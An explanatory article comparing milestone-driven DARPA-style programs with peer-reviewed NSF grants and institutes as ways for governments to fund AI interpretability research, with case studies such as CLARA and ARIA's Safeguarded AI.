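# Milestone-driven and investigator-initiated government funding for AI interpretability research

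## How governments pay for research into the workings of AI models

Interpretability research explains an AI model's behavior, often by studying its internal computation. Governments fund some of this research, mainly in two ways. In milestone-driven funding, an agency sets goals, measures and dates, and keeps paying only while the team meets them. In investigator-initiated funding, researchers propose the question and the method, and keep the award as long as they work in good faith. Many funding schemes combine the two.

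Developers train modern AI models rather than writing their behavior by hand. An automatic procedure adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until its outputs come out right. The research exists because someone can read every one of those numbers and still have no idea why the model gave a particular answer. The White House acknowledged in July 2025 that technologists "often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output" (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025, reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy).

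### Two tools and two goals

Each layer of a language model turns the text it processes into long lists of numbers called activations. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on these activations. To test whether a model keeps track of which statements are true, a team might feed it a thousand statements, half of them false, and record the activations h at one layer. The team then fits a weighted sum, w·h + b, that is positive for the true statements and negative for the false ones. If the same sum also separates true from false statements that the team held back, the activations at that layer carry information about truth. The probe alone can't show whether the model uses that information when it composes an answer.

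A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large dictionary: h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where each d is a fixed direction and nearly all of the f's are zero for any one input. Training penalizes both reconstruction error and the use of many entries at once. Each direction is a candidate feature. To label a feature, a researcher reads the passages on which it is most active. If they are all about bridges, the researcher labels it "bridges", but this is a guess, since the passages may have something else in common.

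Researchers use such tools for two goals. In ambitious interpretability, they try to understand most or all of how a network computes its outputs. In pragmatic interpretability, they use whatever partial understanding helps with a stated practical task, such as finding a hidden flaw. For example, a team pursuing the first goal might build a sparse autoencoder as a step toward a complete inventory of what a model represents, while a team pursuing the second might use the same autoencoder for an afternoon to find out why a model gives bad medical advice, then discard it. Researchers disagree about which goal is worth the effort.

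### The legal forms of an award

An agency that wants to fund either kind of work needs a legal instrument, and in the United States the law partly makes the choice for it. The U.S. Code contains two tests, which go back to an act of 1978. One concerns purpose: does the government mainly want to acquire something for its own direct use, or to support an activity for the public good? The other is whether the agency expects "substantial involvement" while the work is going on. They yield three standard forms:

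- A **procurement contract** is for acquiring goods or services. A firm that builds a model-auditing tool for the Defense Department to run on its own systems would get one.
- A **grant** supports a public purpose, and the agency does not expect to be substantially involved. A university group that studies how language models do arithmetic, and publishes what it finds, is the usual case.
- A **cooperative agreement** has the same purpose as a grant, but the agency does expect to be substantially involved. Its scientists might help to choose the target model, meaning the AI model that the project studies.

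These forms give an agency quite different degrees of control. Colorado State University lists the sponsor's involvement in the scope of work as "none" for a grant, little to substantial for a cooperative agreement, and substantial for a contract. Grants and cooperative agreements follow the government-wide Uniform Guidance, while contracts follow the much more demanding Federal Acquisition Regulation.

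The fourth form, the "other transaction", is a binding agreement that doesn't fit any of the first three. In 1989, Congress authorized the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's agency for high-risk research, to make these agreements. According to DARPA's *Other Transaction Agreements* (2026), a set of training slides, most government purchasing rules do not apply to them, including the standard clauses on changing the work and ending it early. The two sides negotiate those terms instead. A research other transaction supports research, much as a grant does, and the government looks for partners to contribute about half the money where practicable. The government uses a prototype other transaction to buy a prototype, which can be as little as a proof of concept.

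Agencies can negotiate the terms of an other transaction, but they must still follow fiscal law and should use competition as far as they can, according to the *Contracting Cone* from the Defense Acquisition University, the Defense Department's training school for buyers. It lists a fixed price, reimbursement of spending, payment on milestones, and a hybrid as ways to pay, so milestones are allowed but not legally required.

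DARPA often ties payment to milestones. Its template, *Other Transaction Agreement for Prototypes* (2025), includes an attachment for a schedule of milestones and payments, and its trainers advise staff to write milestones that spell out exactly what a team must complete to get paid. The share of funding tied to milestones varies. For an $840 million program to set up a chip-manufacturing research center, DARPA pays 90% of costs on monthly invoices and withholds the other 10% until the team completes key milestones, because much of the early spending goes on equipment and staff and doesn't correspond to any technical achievement. An interpretability project with a large computing bill would be in a similar position.

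Under a prototype agreement, an official can declare the prototype phase a success if the team met its technical goals or agreed metrics, or if it got a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies taking the work further.

A different DARPA award shows that an award's legal form does little to determine how the research is run. Under a research other transaction, DARPA and the semiconductor industry jointly fund seven university-led centers for fundamental research in microelectronics for five years, with one realignment at the midpoint. An industry consortium runs the competition for the centers, and DARPA's program managers serve on the governing council only as subject experts. Although DARPA is the agency best known for milestones, this arrangement is close to what is usually called an institute award, a grant of about five years to a center that chooses many of its own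 projects.

### Four questions to ask of any funding scheme

It is more useful to ask who decides what than to go by the legal name. A program manager is the agency official who designs a program, selects teams and supervises them. DARPA calls the teams it pays performers. A go/no-go review is a scheduled decision to continue or end a project, based on stated criteria. Merit review is how the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main US funder of basic research outside medicine, judges proposals with the help of outside experts.

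| | Milestone-driven program | Investigator-initiated grant | Institute award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who picks the topic? | The program manager | The researcher | The agency names a broad area, and the center sets an agenda within it |
| Who picks the project? | The program manager, from competing proposals | The agency, with advice from outside experts | Reviewers pick the center, and the center picks many of the projects |
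| What is fixed in advance? | Goals, measures and review dates | The budget, the term and a proposed line of work | The budget, the term and a theme |
| Who can stop the work early? | The program manager, at a go/no-go review | The agency, on grounds in the award's terms | The agency, on grounds in the award's terms |

The columns describe typical cases, and real schemes differ from them. For instance, an agency can publish a list of its own problems and invite short projects on them, as in the AI Forge effort. This specifies the topic closely without committing anyone to a long program.

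Practice is changing fastest in the bottom row. Custom is part of what protects a grant once it is awarded, though researchers tend to think of it as safe. The current federal rule, as published in the online code eCFR, lets an agency end a grant under the award's terms, including, where the law allows, when the award "no longer effectuates the program goals or agency priorities". The second Trump administration has ended billions of dollars' worth of grants, often citing such clauses. On July 17, 2026, a federal court in Massachusetts ruled for a group of states that had challenged the practice, the National Law Review reported.

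The White House budget office and 41 other agencies have proposed to widen the clause that lets agencies end awards. According to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026), an agency could end or suspend an award whenever it judged that doing so was in its own interest, as far as the law permits. Senior appointees would also review applications before the agency made an award, and check that discretionary awards "demonstrably advance the President's policy priorities" where that applies.

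Congress passed a stopgap spending law on September 2 that delays the proposed OMB grants rule until December 11, 2026, according to *President Signs Continuing Resolution Extending FY26 Funding to December*, a notice from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC). The American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS) opposes the rule and is campaigning for a longer delay. Its *Ask Congress to Extend the Block on the Proposed OMB Grants Rule* reports that NSF has already removed from its draft guidance the provisions based only on the proposal, but that other agencies are still writing parts of it into their policies.

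If the rule takes effect, it will weaken and perhaps reverse one of the standard contrasts between the two funding models, because either kind of project could then end early. A performer facing a go/no-go review at least knows the criteria beforehand, whereas a grant holder would have to guess what a future official will think is in the agency's interest.

### Why "milestones against freedom" is two choices

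In *ARPA*, a slide deck on DARPA and its imitators, the innovation scholar Erica Fuchs classifies research funding on a grid with two axes. One axis is whether ideas start with investigators or with a mission that the funder sets. The other is whether the investigators or an empowered program staff control the work once it is under way. People often argue about research funding as if it varied along only one line, from strict milestones to free inquiry.

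At the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private charity that funds biomedical scientists, investigators both start the ideas and run the work. DARPA takes the opposite approach, with a mission that guides the ideas and a strong staff that directs the work. HHMI was founded in 1953 to "push the boundaries of knowledge", as Fuchs puts it, and DARPA in 1958 to "prevent technological surprise".

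The grid needs two axes because Fuchs also includes venture capital and the Gates Foundation, which are easiest to understand as mixed cases. A venture capitalist waits for founders to bring ideas and then supervises the company closely. A foundation can choose a disease to fight and then let the scientists it funds direct their own work.

A government can combine milestone-driven and investigator-initiated funding for interpretability research in two ways. It could name a problem, such as detecting hidden flaws in a model, choose good teams, and leave them alone for five years. Or it could let researchers propose their own questions and then supervise the projects it funds closely, with a review every year.

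Who chooses the problem and how tightly the funder controls the work are separate questions, and each of the usual arguments applies to only one of them. The argument that nobody can schedule a discovery is an objection to tight control, but a funder could accept it and still choose the problem. Another common argument is that academics left to themselves will study what is publishable rather than what is needed. That is an objection to letting investigators choose the topic, and doesn't by itself justify quarterly milestones. Someone could consistently accept both arguments and want the funder to choose the problem but give researchers freedom in how they work on it.

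The grid slightly overstates how top-down DARPA is. Fuchs describes the agency's program design as "bottom-up", with ideas flowing to program managers rather than originating with them. One manager told Fuchs how a program on silicon-germanium, a semiconductor material, began. A UCLA researcher showed the manager a two-point plot of how the material's electrical properties changed with the share of germanium. "Two dots don't make a program", the manager replied, and asked for a third. It arrived by fax the next day, and the manager sent a small starter award. The manager also phoned a contact at IBM, learned that IBM had been looking at the same effect, and funded that work too, with about $2 million. The idea came from the researchers, and the manager added a quick test of it and a second team.

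DARPA's approach has also changed over time. According to Fuchs, in the 1960s the agency put scientific merit ahead of military need and prized independence. It added mid-term exams and measures of success in the 1970s under its director George Heilmeier, and began to emphasize milestones, phases and accountability under Tony Tether in the 2000s. Recommending "the DARPA model" for interpretability is therefore ambiguous unless the period is specified.

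### The instruction in the 2025 AI Action Plan

The White House's AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, recommends a "technology development program" to advance AI interpretability, control, and robustness. DARPA would lead it in collaboration with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, describes interpretability as understanding how AI systems work, control as making sure that they stay under human control, and robustness as withstanding attacks. The White House's stated reason for the program is as much military as scientific. If nobody can predict what a model will do, it is hard to use the model in defense or anywhere else that lives are at stake.

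The three agencies are an unusual combination. DARPA brings program managers, and NSF brings merit review and long experience of letting researchers choose their questions, which puts much of its ordinary grant-making near HHMI's corner of the grid. CAISI, which was called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025, is part of the government's standards agency. It tests the most advanced American and foreign models, so it could plausibly supply the measures that a milestone-driven program needs.

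The plan's wording could also support either goal. "Technology development" suggests tools that someone will use, which fits the pragmatic goal. But the next recommendation prioritizes "fundamental advancements" in the same three areas in the coming national strategy for AI research, and that phrase would fit ambitious work at least as well. The recommendation to DARPA includes no budget, duration or measure of success. The White House picked the topic and the lead agency, and left the agencies to decide who would choose the projects, how much to fix in advance, and who could stop the projects.

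## The case for programs with milestones and a program manager

Supporters of milestone-driven funding believe some problems stay unsolved because nobody is in charge of them. Each research group does the part it is good at and can publish. Nobody checks whether the parts fit together or takes money away from approaches that have stopped working. If an agency gives one expert a budget, a deadline, and the authority to choose teams and move money between them, those teams can build something that none of them would have built alone.

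In *Serving as a DARPA PM*, Fisher (2021) makes this case from experience. Kathleen Fisher, a computer scientist, managed programs at DARPA from 2011 to 2014 and now runs the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Her program HACMS spent $80 million over four and a half years on formal methods, which are techniques for proving mathematically that software does what it should. These methods were widely thought to work only on toy problems. In 2017, professional hackers attacked a Boeing helicopter while it was flying with two test pilots aboard. They knew its systems well and started with full control of one section of its mission computer, but they could not break out of that section or disrupt the aircraft.

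### A DARPA program from start to finish

Applicants for a program manager job at DARPA have to submit a preliminary idea for a program. Managers typically stay for three to five years, though DARPA's *What is a Program Manager?* currently lists a term of two years with a possible extension to four. According to *Innovation at DARPA* (DARPA, 2016), the agency prints each manager's leaving date on their badge. The short terms are supposed to create urgency and bring in new ideas. They also mean that a program soon passes to a new manager, who has no loyalty to it and can cut the parts that aren't working.

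The manager then has to answer the questions that George Heilmeier drew up as DARPA's director. DARPA's *The Heilmeier Catechism* lists eight. The table paraphrases them and gives invented answers for a program on finding hidden flaws in AI models.

| Question | A possible answer |
|---|---|
| What are you trying to do, in plain words? | Find harmful habits in a model that its developer hasn't noticed |
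| How do people do it today, and what limits them? | They test the model's answers, and miss habits that only appear in rare situations |
| What is new, and why should it work? | Teams will also look for traces of the habit in the model's activations |
| Who cares? | The Defense Department, which has to decide which models to use |
| What are the risks? | The tools may only find the kinds of flaw that testers think of planting |
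| How much will it cost? | $60 million |
| How long will it take? | Four years |
| What are the mid-term and final "exams"? | After two years, find half the flaws that a separate team has planted in a small model. After four, find 80% of them in a large one, with few false alarms |

A manager who wanted to explain everything a network computes could also answer most of these questions, but probably not the one about exams.

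Fisher adds the question of why DARPA should be the one to do it. To find convincing answers, managers visit laboratories, hold workshops and talk to possible users. They can also send researchers a request for information. DARPA promises to keep the replies confidential, so researchers will describe work they would otherwise keep to themselves. After some months, the manager pitches the program to the agency's leaders, with thirty minutes to present and thirty for questions. DARPA's director and deputy director make the final decision themselves, because they think committee votes favor safe choices.

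The next step is the broad agency announcement, a public call for proposals. Fisher calls it a "meta-grant proposal" because the manager describes a whole program and asks others to propose the pieces. According to DARPA's guide to these announcements (2023), the call generally includes the program's goals, measures and thresholds, and applicants get at least 45 days to respond. Managers may talk freely with applicants before they submit, but may not replace an applicant's ideas with their own or share a competitor's.

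At DARPA, only government employees can review whole proposals, though outside experts may comment on the parts in their field. The program manager reads everything and recommends which proposals to fund, drawing on the reviews and on "the PM's own independent judgment". The head of the manager's office then checks that the choices fit DARPA's mission and that the reviewers followed the rules.

Once work starts, the manager visits the performers, reads their reports, and looks for teams that need more money or should talk to each other. In many programs, a separate team checks the performers' results. Programs usually run in phases, with a go/no-go review between them. Some programs end early. One DARPA program aimed to launch small satellites cheaply from aircraft, but tests showed that its new fuel was dangerously unstable. DARPA stopped developing the launch vehicle at the end of 2015,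 partly because commercial launches were getting cheaper. Pamela Melroy, then deputy director of one of DARPA's offices, said she had "never seen a place as willing to stop funding".

That is DARPA's own account, and it doesn't include how often projects end this way. It does include a case suggesting that managers can fail without being penalized. A hypersonic glider flew in 2010 and 2011, and DARPA named the person in charge its program manager of the year even though both flights ended after about nine minutes and the first was planned to last thirty.

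The last step is to get someone to use the result. The manager is primarily responsible for this step, which can take another five to ten years. One manager, Jeff Rogers, wanted soldiers to wear a pressure sensor that would record their exposure to explosions. He described his design to Special Forces troops, who told him they would never wear it. After he discussed with them what they would wear, his program changed the design, and 10,000 soldiers were soon wearing the new sensor in the field.

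### Four elements that depend on each other

The working paper *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018; published in final form in 2019) reduces this way of working to four elements, based on DARPA and its younger counterpart in the Department of Energy, ARPA-E.

- **Flexible organization.** The agency has few layers, reports directly to the top of its department, hires outside the normal civil service rules, and can write unusual contracts quickly.
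- **Program design by managers.** Managers look for a gap that a targeted investment could fill, and often set a number to aim for. In 2010, an ARPA-E program on storing electricity only considered ideas with a projected cost of $100 per kilowatt-hour.
- **Discretion in selection.** Managers can fund a proposal that reviewers disagree about. Averaging reviewers' scores tends to favor proposals that nobody objects to, which is bad for novel ideas.
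- **Active management.** Managers change budgets, tasks and milestones during the work, and sometimes cancel it. At ARPA-E they have extended projects and raised budgets more often than they have cut them.

The authors suggest that these elements work best together, because a manager who picks risky projects needs to be able to stop the ones that go wrong. They also use this point to answer the worry that milestones leave researchers no room to explore. In an ARPA program, some of the researchers' freedom passes to the manager, who does most of the exploring by choosing the problem, backing competing approaches and changing course as results come in.

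If this hypothesis is right, an agency that copied only the milestones would get the worst features of both models. But Azoulay and colleagues say that nobody has yet studied how the elements interact in research programs.

This funding model depends heavily on hiring. The more freedom managers have, the more damage a poor one can do, a problem that has been called "the dark side of discretion". One DARPA office director estimated that 30% of new managers turn out to be "amazing", and said that you can't tell in advance which ones. Managers have often left by the time anyone knows whether their program mattered. For interpretability, an agency would need someone who knows the field well enough to overrule its experts and is willing to leave a research job for a few years.

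### Does interpretability meet the conditions?

Azoulay and colleagues recommend the model for only some research. They think it suits work with a clear mission, on an early-stage technology, in a field where good ideas have trouble reaching users.

They define a mission as something with measurable goals and sub-goals. They say the BRAIN Initiative, a US program to transform understanding of the human brain, is probably a poor fit because how well scientists understand the brain "is not practically measurable". Ambitious interpretability has the same problem, since it is hard to measure how well researchers understand a network. It has some advantages over neuroscience, because researchers can read every number in a network, change any of them and run it again. Researchers can also replace part of a network with their explanation of that part and measure how much worse the whole network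 performs. It's still unclear how much of this would count as understanding. Pragmatic interpretability can set measurable goals much more easily because it starts with a stated task.

The condition about timing uses the idea of an S-curve. Plot a technology's performance P against the total research effort E that people have put into it, and the line often rises slowly, then steeply, then levels off. One formula with this shape is

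P = P_max / (1 + e^(−k(E − E₀))),

where P_max is the ceiling, k sets the steepness and E₀ is the midpoint. The gain from a little more effort is then kP(1 − P/P_max). This is small at the start, largest when performance is halfway to the ceiling, and small again near the top. A "nascent" S-curve is the flat part at the beginning, where a technology exists and has great potential but few people have worked on it. Investors who want quick returns have little reason to pay for this part.

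Interpretability may well be at that stage. Probes and sparse autoencoders exist, but nobody can yet use them to certify that a model is safe. Drawing the curve, however, requires an agreed measure of performance. For a tool that finds planted flaws, the share of flaws found would work. There is no such measure for a full account of a network, so it's hard to know whether current methods are about to improve quickly or are already near their limit.

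Ambitious interpretability faces an even bigger obstacle because its whole purpose is understanding. The paper places the ARPA model in research that aims at use, and treats new fundamental understanding as something a project may produce along the way.

Their remaining condition is an inefficient innovation system, in which private firms won't do the work or can't get it to users. *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* (Kraprayoon, 2025), a memo for the Federation of American Scientists, argues that AI has this problem. Companies fix the failures that cost them money, such as a chatbot that gives bad customer service. They have less reason to pay for fundamental research into what models can do and why, which is expensive and brings little immediate return.

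I think this is only partly true of interpretability, since some leading AI companies have their own interpretability teams. Those companies also control access to the most capable models, a different kind of inefficiency that a government program might be able to reduce.

### What a program could do for the field

Kraprayoon's memo covers AI assurance and security in general, but much of the case carries over to interpretability.

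One argument is that a program manager can coordinate interpretability groups, which might otherwise choose different target models and tools and produce results that are hard to combine. The manager could have all the teams study the same model and share their code. Kraprayoon proposes a consortium led by DARPA and NSF, in which companies would provide access to models and computing credits. In return, they would get early access to the results, shared rights to them, and government-funded researchers working on their problems. A single university group would struggle to negotiate such an agreement. DARPA managers also see introducing people to each other as part of their job. Azoulay and colleagues quote one who said in an interview, "You get communities together that don't naturally talk".

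A program can also pay for common tests. A separate team could plant flaws in a set of models and see which funded teams find them. Researchers get little credit for building tests for other people's methods, so they tend to neglect this work. A good target can influence people outside the program too. The $100 target from ARPA-E's storage program became the battery industry's usual benchmark.

A bad target could spread in the same way. Finding planted flaws is a proxy task, a measurable stand-in for the real goal. If planted flaws are easier to find than natural ones, a program could push a whole field toward tools that do well on the test and badly in practice. DARPA's earlier Explainable AI program also had a common evaluation plan, so it offers some experience to learn from.

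Programs can also pay for engineering. Applying a method to a very large model takes software engineers and a lot of computing, and might not produce many papers. HACMS is the precedent, and Fisher argues that a program can achieve things far beyond what one professor's group can.

Finally, a program can start with a user who is waiting for the result. The Defense Department wants to know how a model will behave before relying on it, and its staff could tell researchers early that a tool is too slow or built for the wrong question, as the Special Forces troops did with the sensor. It's harder to name a user who is waiting for a complete account of a network.

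Kraprayoon's memo recommends quick NSF grants for more fundamental research. Where clear milestones are achievable, it recommends commitments to buy the finished technology and focused research organizations, which are teams set up to reach one technical goal. Its example is a secure computing environment for training large models, which is much easier to specify than an explanation of how a model works.

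### CLARA, a current DARPA program

DARPA's 2026 program CLARA (Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering) is close to interpretability research. According to DARPA's *CLARA* (2026), it will combine machine learning with automated reasoning, software that draws conclusions from explicit rules and can show its proof. The teams will build new systems that people can follow. They won't explain existing models, so this isn't interpretability research in the usual sense.

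Grosof (2026), in *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, a presentation by the program's manager, sets out a feasibility study of fifteen months and then a proof of concept of nine months. Milestones come every quarter. These are the main measures for the teams developing new methods:

| Measure | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | Automatic proofs for the system's answers, with no more errors than the best existing system | The same |
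| Reliability on combined tasks | Better than the best existing system | The same |
| Kinds of AI combined | At least one of machine learning and one of automated reasoning | At least two of machine learning and one of automated reasoning |
| Computing time | Grows no faster than a power of the input size when the system runs | The same, and also when it trains |
| Training data needed | Not measured | Less than the best existing system |

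DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) caps each award at $2 million across both phases. The second phase is an option, so winning an award does not guarantee funding for the last nine months.

The program leaves researchers more choice than its table of measures suggests. Each team proposes its own application, data and benchmark, and independent evaluators check the results. The evaluators also write scenarios for two hackathons, where teams have to combine their tools with everyone else's. One applicant asked whether teams would tune their methods to those scenarios. DARPA replied that the hackathons count for only part of one of the six measures, and that it doesn't expect the evaluators to start writing scenarios until the teams have proposed their applications. The prizes for winning both hackathons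 come to at most $60,000, or 3% of the maximum award. Teams might choose easy benchmarks, but the evaluators have a say in what counts as the best existing system, which should reduce that risk.

CLARA was also quick to set up. DARPA published the call for proposals on February 10, 2026, and planned to start work on June 22, according to an amendment to the call (DARPA, 2026). The planned award lag, or time from the call to the start of funded work, was therefore 132 days. CLARA belongs to a group of small, fast programs for which DARPA aims to make awards within 120 days of the call. After DARPA gave applicants an extra week, the target date for awards was day 126.

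Grosof classifies CLARA as basic research, which Azoulay and colleagues consider a poor fit for the ARPA model. DARPA can still set milestones for it because its central idea is defined mathematically, so researchers can check whether a proof is valid. Nobody has an equivalent test for whether an explanation of a neural network is right. An interpretability program would also need more resources, because DARPA won't give CLARA teams a model to work on, access to one, or computing beyond what their budgets can buy, and $2 million over two years wouldn't pay for much work on the largest models.

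### Safeguarded AI, and whether directors really change course

Much of the case for this kind of funding depends on the claim that the program manager will change or stop work when the facts change. A recent test is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program that began in mid-2024 at ARIA, the agency the UK modeled on DARPA. Its aim was to get AI to produce designs and software with mathematical guarantees of safety, using new tools, specialized machine learning, and applications in areas such as energy networks.

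For the machine learning part of its Safeguarded AI program, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single nonprofit. According to the program's funding page, ARIA first paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. Shortly before applications closed, the program's director, David Dalrymple, told two colleagues that he would probably not choose any of them. AI companies' models were improving so fast that he expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple recalls that the agency's chief technology officer asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple hadn't realized this was possible. The chief executive agreed during a call soon afterward.

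In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), the program's revised plan, Ammann, who took over from Dalrymple as director, explains that ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. Ammann's second reason for changing the plan is that countries had become less likely to agree that powerful AI should only operate behind mathematical safety checks. ARIA also dropped a planned second round of applications to physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. New cybersecurity teams work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks what they build.

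So directors do change course quickly, but ARIA redirected money it hadn't yet committed, which is easier than stopping a project with people working on it. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the existing application projects will run to their scheduled end, and the contracts for the tools haven't changed. No one had missed a milestone, and Dalrymple acted on news from outside the program, so the change is better evidence for giving directors discretion than for go/no-go reviews.

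A researcher with a flexible grant could have noticed the same trend and dropped the same line of work, but couldn't have moved £18 million to other people's projects. That power would be useful in interpretability, where a new model can make a project out of date. But it also means that one manager's mistake can affect the whole program. If companies' models don't develop the abilities that Dalrymple expected, the program no longer has a dedicated team working on them.

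### Why it is hard to tell whether the model works

Azoulay and colleagues admit that the evidence for the ARPA model is thin. The model's supporters expect a few huge successes to make up for many failures, so even an excellent agency could easily go years without one and look useless. Suppose one project in a thousand leads to a breakthrough, and an agency funds a hundred projects a year. Over ten years it should expect one breakthrough, but it has a 37% chance of getting none (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). Azoulay and colleagues also knew of only two academic researchers who had ever had access to DARPA's internal archives. When they wrote, ARPA-E had no success comparable to the internet or GPS.

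Supporters of the model sometimes make it even harder to judge. In *Visions of ARPA* (2020), a collection from the British think tank Policy Exchange, Mansfield and Owen wanted the UK's new agency to cut off failing projects ruthlessly. They also wanted the government to judge the agency by the impact of its successes, and thought it would be too cautious if more than half its projects fully succeeded. This is reasonable advice for an agency that takes risks, but it means a long run of failures proves very little. In the foreword, William Schneider of the US Defense Science Board welcomes the plan for a British agency but describes earlier attempts to copy DARPA as "unblemished by success".

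## The case for peer-reviewed grants and multi-year institutes

Before an agency can call for proposals to a DARPA-style program, it has to decide what the program should build. That decision is hard in interpretability because experienced researchers still disagree about what the basic parts of a neural network are and what would count as an explanation of a network. Supporters of investigator-initiated funding therefore think the government should pay many capable researchers to follow their own best guesses for long enough to find out which are right.

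NSF grew out of this idea. Vannevar Bush, who ran American military research during the Second World War, proposed in 1945 that the government should pay for basic research and let researchers choose the projects on merit. Sixty years later William Wulf, a computer scientist who had run NSF's computing directorate, told Congress it was hard to think of a better "poster child" for Bush's system than computer science. He was speaking at a hearing on whether the government was backing away from that system. The hearing record, the House Committee on Science's *The Future of Computer Science Research in the U.S.* (2005), is still one of the best sources on the disagreement.

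### From proposal to grant

Suppose a professor wants to find out how language models track what each character in a story knows. Even if no agency has asked for this research, the professor can propose it to one of NSF's standing programs or in response to a call on a broad theme that covers it. According to NSF's *Merit Review Process*, applicants may suggest reviewers and name people they would rather avoid.

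A program officer at NSF then chooses outside experts, who send in written reviews, meet as a panel, or do both. NSF's *How We Make Funding Decisions* gives the two criteria they must apply. Intellectual merit is the project's potential to advance knowledge. Broader impacts are its potential to benefit society and help achieve specific outcomes that society wants. The professor might argue that the project would explain a basic ability of language models (intellectual merit), and that a model that tracks what people know could also mislead them (broader impacts). Neither criterion requires a numerical target, so a proposal can do well even if its author can't answer Heilmeier's question about exams.

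The reviewers only advise the program officer, who weighs their comments and recommends an award or a rejection to a more senior official, traditionally the head of the officer's division. Officers can also consider things that reviewers of a single proposal can't easily judge, such as whether an award would build capacity in a new and promising area. NSF's officers therefore have some of the discretion that DARPA's managers have, but they use it to choose among other people's ideas.

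NSF tries to give applicants an answer within six months. Researchers typically get about 90 days to write a proposal after a call comes out, and the paperwork after a decision takes about another 30 days, so the time from call to award is around ten months, more than twice what DARPA planned for CLARA.

A small grant in NSF's core computing programs has typically been worth up to $600,000 over three years, which might support two doctoral students and part of the professor's summer salary. The professor sends NSF an annual progress report, which doesn't have to show that the project hit a target. NSF's rules let grant holders follow up interesting leads and switch to a more promising method, but they need permission to change the project's objectives or scope. If the students discover after eight months that the model handles pronouns strangely, they can spend the next year studying that.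 A team in a milestone-driven program could ask to do the same, and a good manager might agree, but the next milestone would still be due until the manager changed it.

### How an institute differs

An institute award gives a center the same kind of freedom on a larger scale. NSF's *National Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), a call for proposals, offered each institute $16 million to $20 million over four to five years. Institutes are supposed to take on larger, longer-term problems than ordinary grants can support. They must also combine foundational research with what NSF calls "use-inspired" research, which looks for new methods by working on a real application. An interpretability institute could therefore pursue ambitious and pragmatic goals at the same time.

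| | Small NSF grant | NSF AI institute | CLARA award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Up to about $600,000 | $16–20 million | Up to $2 million |
| Length | About three years | Four to five years | Two years, with the last nine months optional |
| Time from call to award | About ten months | About two years | About four months (planned) |
| Regular check | Annual report | Annual report and site visits | Quarterly milestones |

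The two-year wait comes from the call NSF published on August 1, 2023. For two of its three themes, preliminary proposals were due by January 12, 2024, and full proposals by May 17. NSF announced five institutes on July 29, 2025, including one on materials discovery, which was among those themes. Two years is a very long time in AI, but a center only has to wait that long once. After that, its director can put a student on a new question within weeks, without writing another proposal. A professor who relies on small grants has to wait ten months for each one.

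NSF makes these awards as cooperative agreements. For large centers, it usually sends outside experts on site visits, and it can cut a center's funding after a bad one. These visits somewhat resemble go/no-go reviews, except that the visitors judge the center as a whole, so a center with eight dull projects and two excellent ones might do very well. NSF can also renew an institute. The July 2025 awards included a second five-year term for the Institute for Foundations of Machine Learning, which is led by the University of Texas at Austin and was first funded by NSF in 2020.

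### Why let researchers choose?

Wulf told the committee that ideas take about fifteen years to get from the laboratory to a product, and that nobody can predict which ones will matter. If an agency stops funding new ideas, industry doesn't notice at first because it is still using up the old ones. The loss never shows up in a program's results because it consists of things that never get invented. Fifteen years is a past average for information technology, and the delay is probably shorter for AI, but the difficulty of predicting which ideas will matter doesn't depend on the length of the delay.

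Another argument for open calls is that knowledge about neural networks is scattered. A student might have noticed that a certain probe fails on long inputs, while a statistician might know a better way to test whether two features are the same. A program manager can visit laboratories and ask, as DARPA's managers do, but will hear only some of what people know. Open calls let people act on their knowledge without first convincing a manager to build a program around it.

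Suppose, for illustration, that a typical approach to interpretability has a 5% chance of leading to something important, and that an agency has $18 million. It could make thirty grants of $600,000, each for a different approach. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or about 79%. Alternatively, a program manager could choose five approaches and give each team $3.6 million. If each of the manager's picks is twice as likely to succeed as a typical approach, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. To match the thirty grants, each pick would have to be about five times as likely to succeed as a typical approach.

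This argument makes two assumptions that a critic could attack. The first is that $600,000 is enough to find out whether an approach works. It probably is for a study of a small network, but it may not be for a method that only works on very large models, in which case thirty small grants could easily produce thirty inconclusive papers. The second is that the approaches are really different. If twenty of the thirty professors propose improvements to sparse autoencoders because that is what reviewers are used to, the agency is funding far fewer than thirty distinct approaches. The committee's background paper acknowledges that peer review takes in a wider range of views but "tends to be more conservative".

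Milestone reviews can also interrupt doctoral students' projects. A doctorate usually takes five or six years, so a student whose project has a go/no-go review every eighteen months will face about three. If the project has an 85% chance of passing each one, the student has a 61% chance of finishing on the same project (0.85³ ≈ 0.61). Some students can move to another grant, but they may have to start a new topic.

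Wulf's own field, computer security, is a useful comparison because it was also small and badly needed. In 2001, by Wulf's estimate, American universities produced seven PhDs a year in it. By 2005 they produced perhaps twenty, and the field's largest conference attracted about 200 people, against 50,000 for computer graphics. Wulf wanted more money for the field but thought predictable funding mattered more. Academics build a reputation over decades, so the best ones avoid any subject that looks like a fad. In principle, an agency could provide steady support for a subject through a series of milestone-driven programs, but in practice each DARPA program depends on a manager who will leave within a few years.

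### What NSF has bought

NSF reports on its *Super Intelligence* page that it invests more than $700 million a year in AI, but very little of this is obviously for interpretability.

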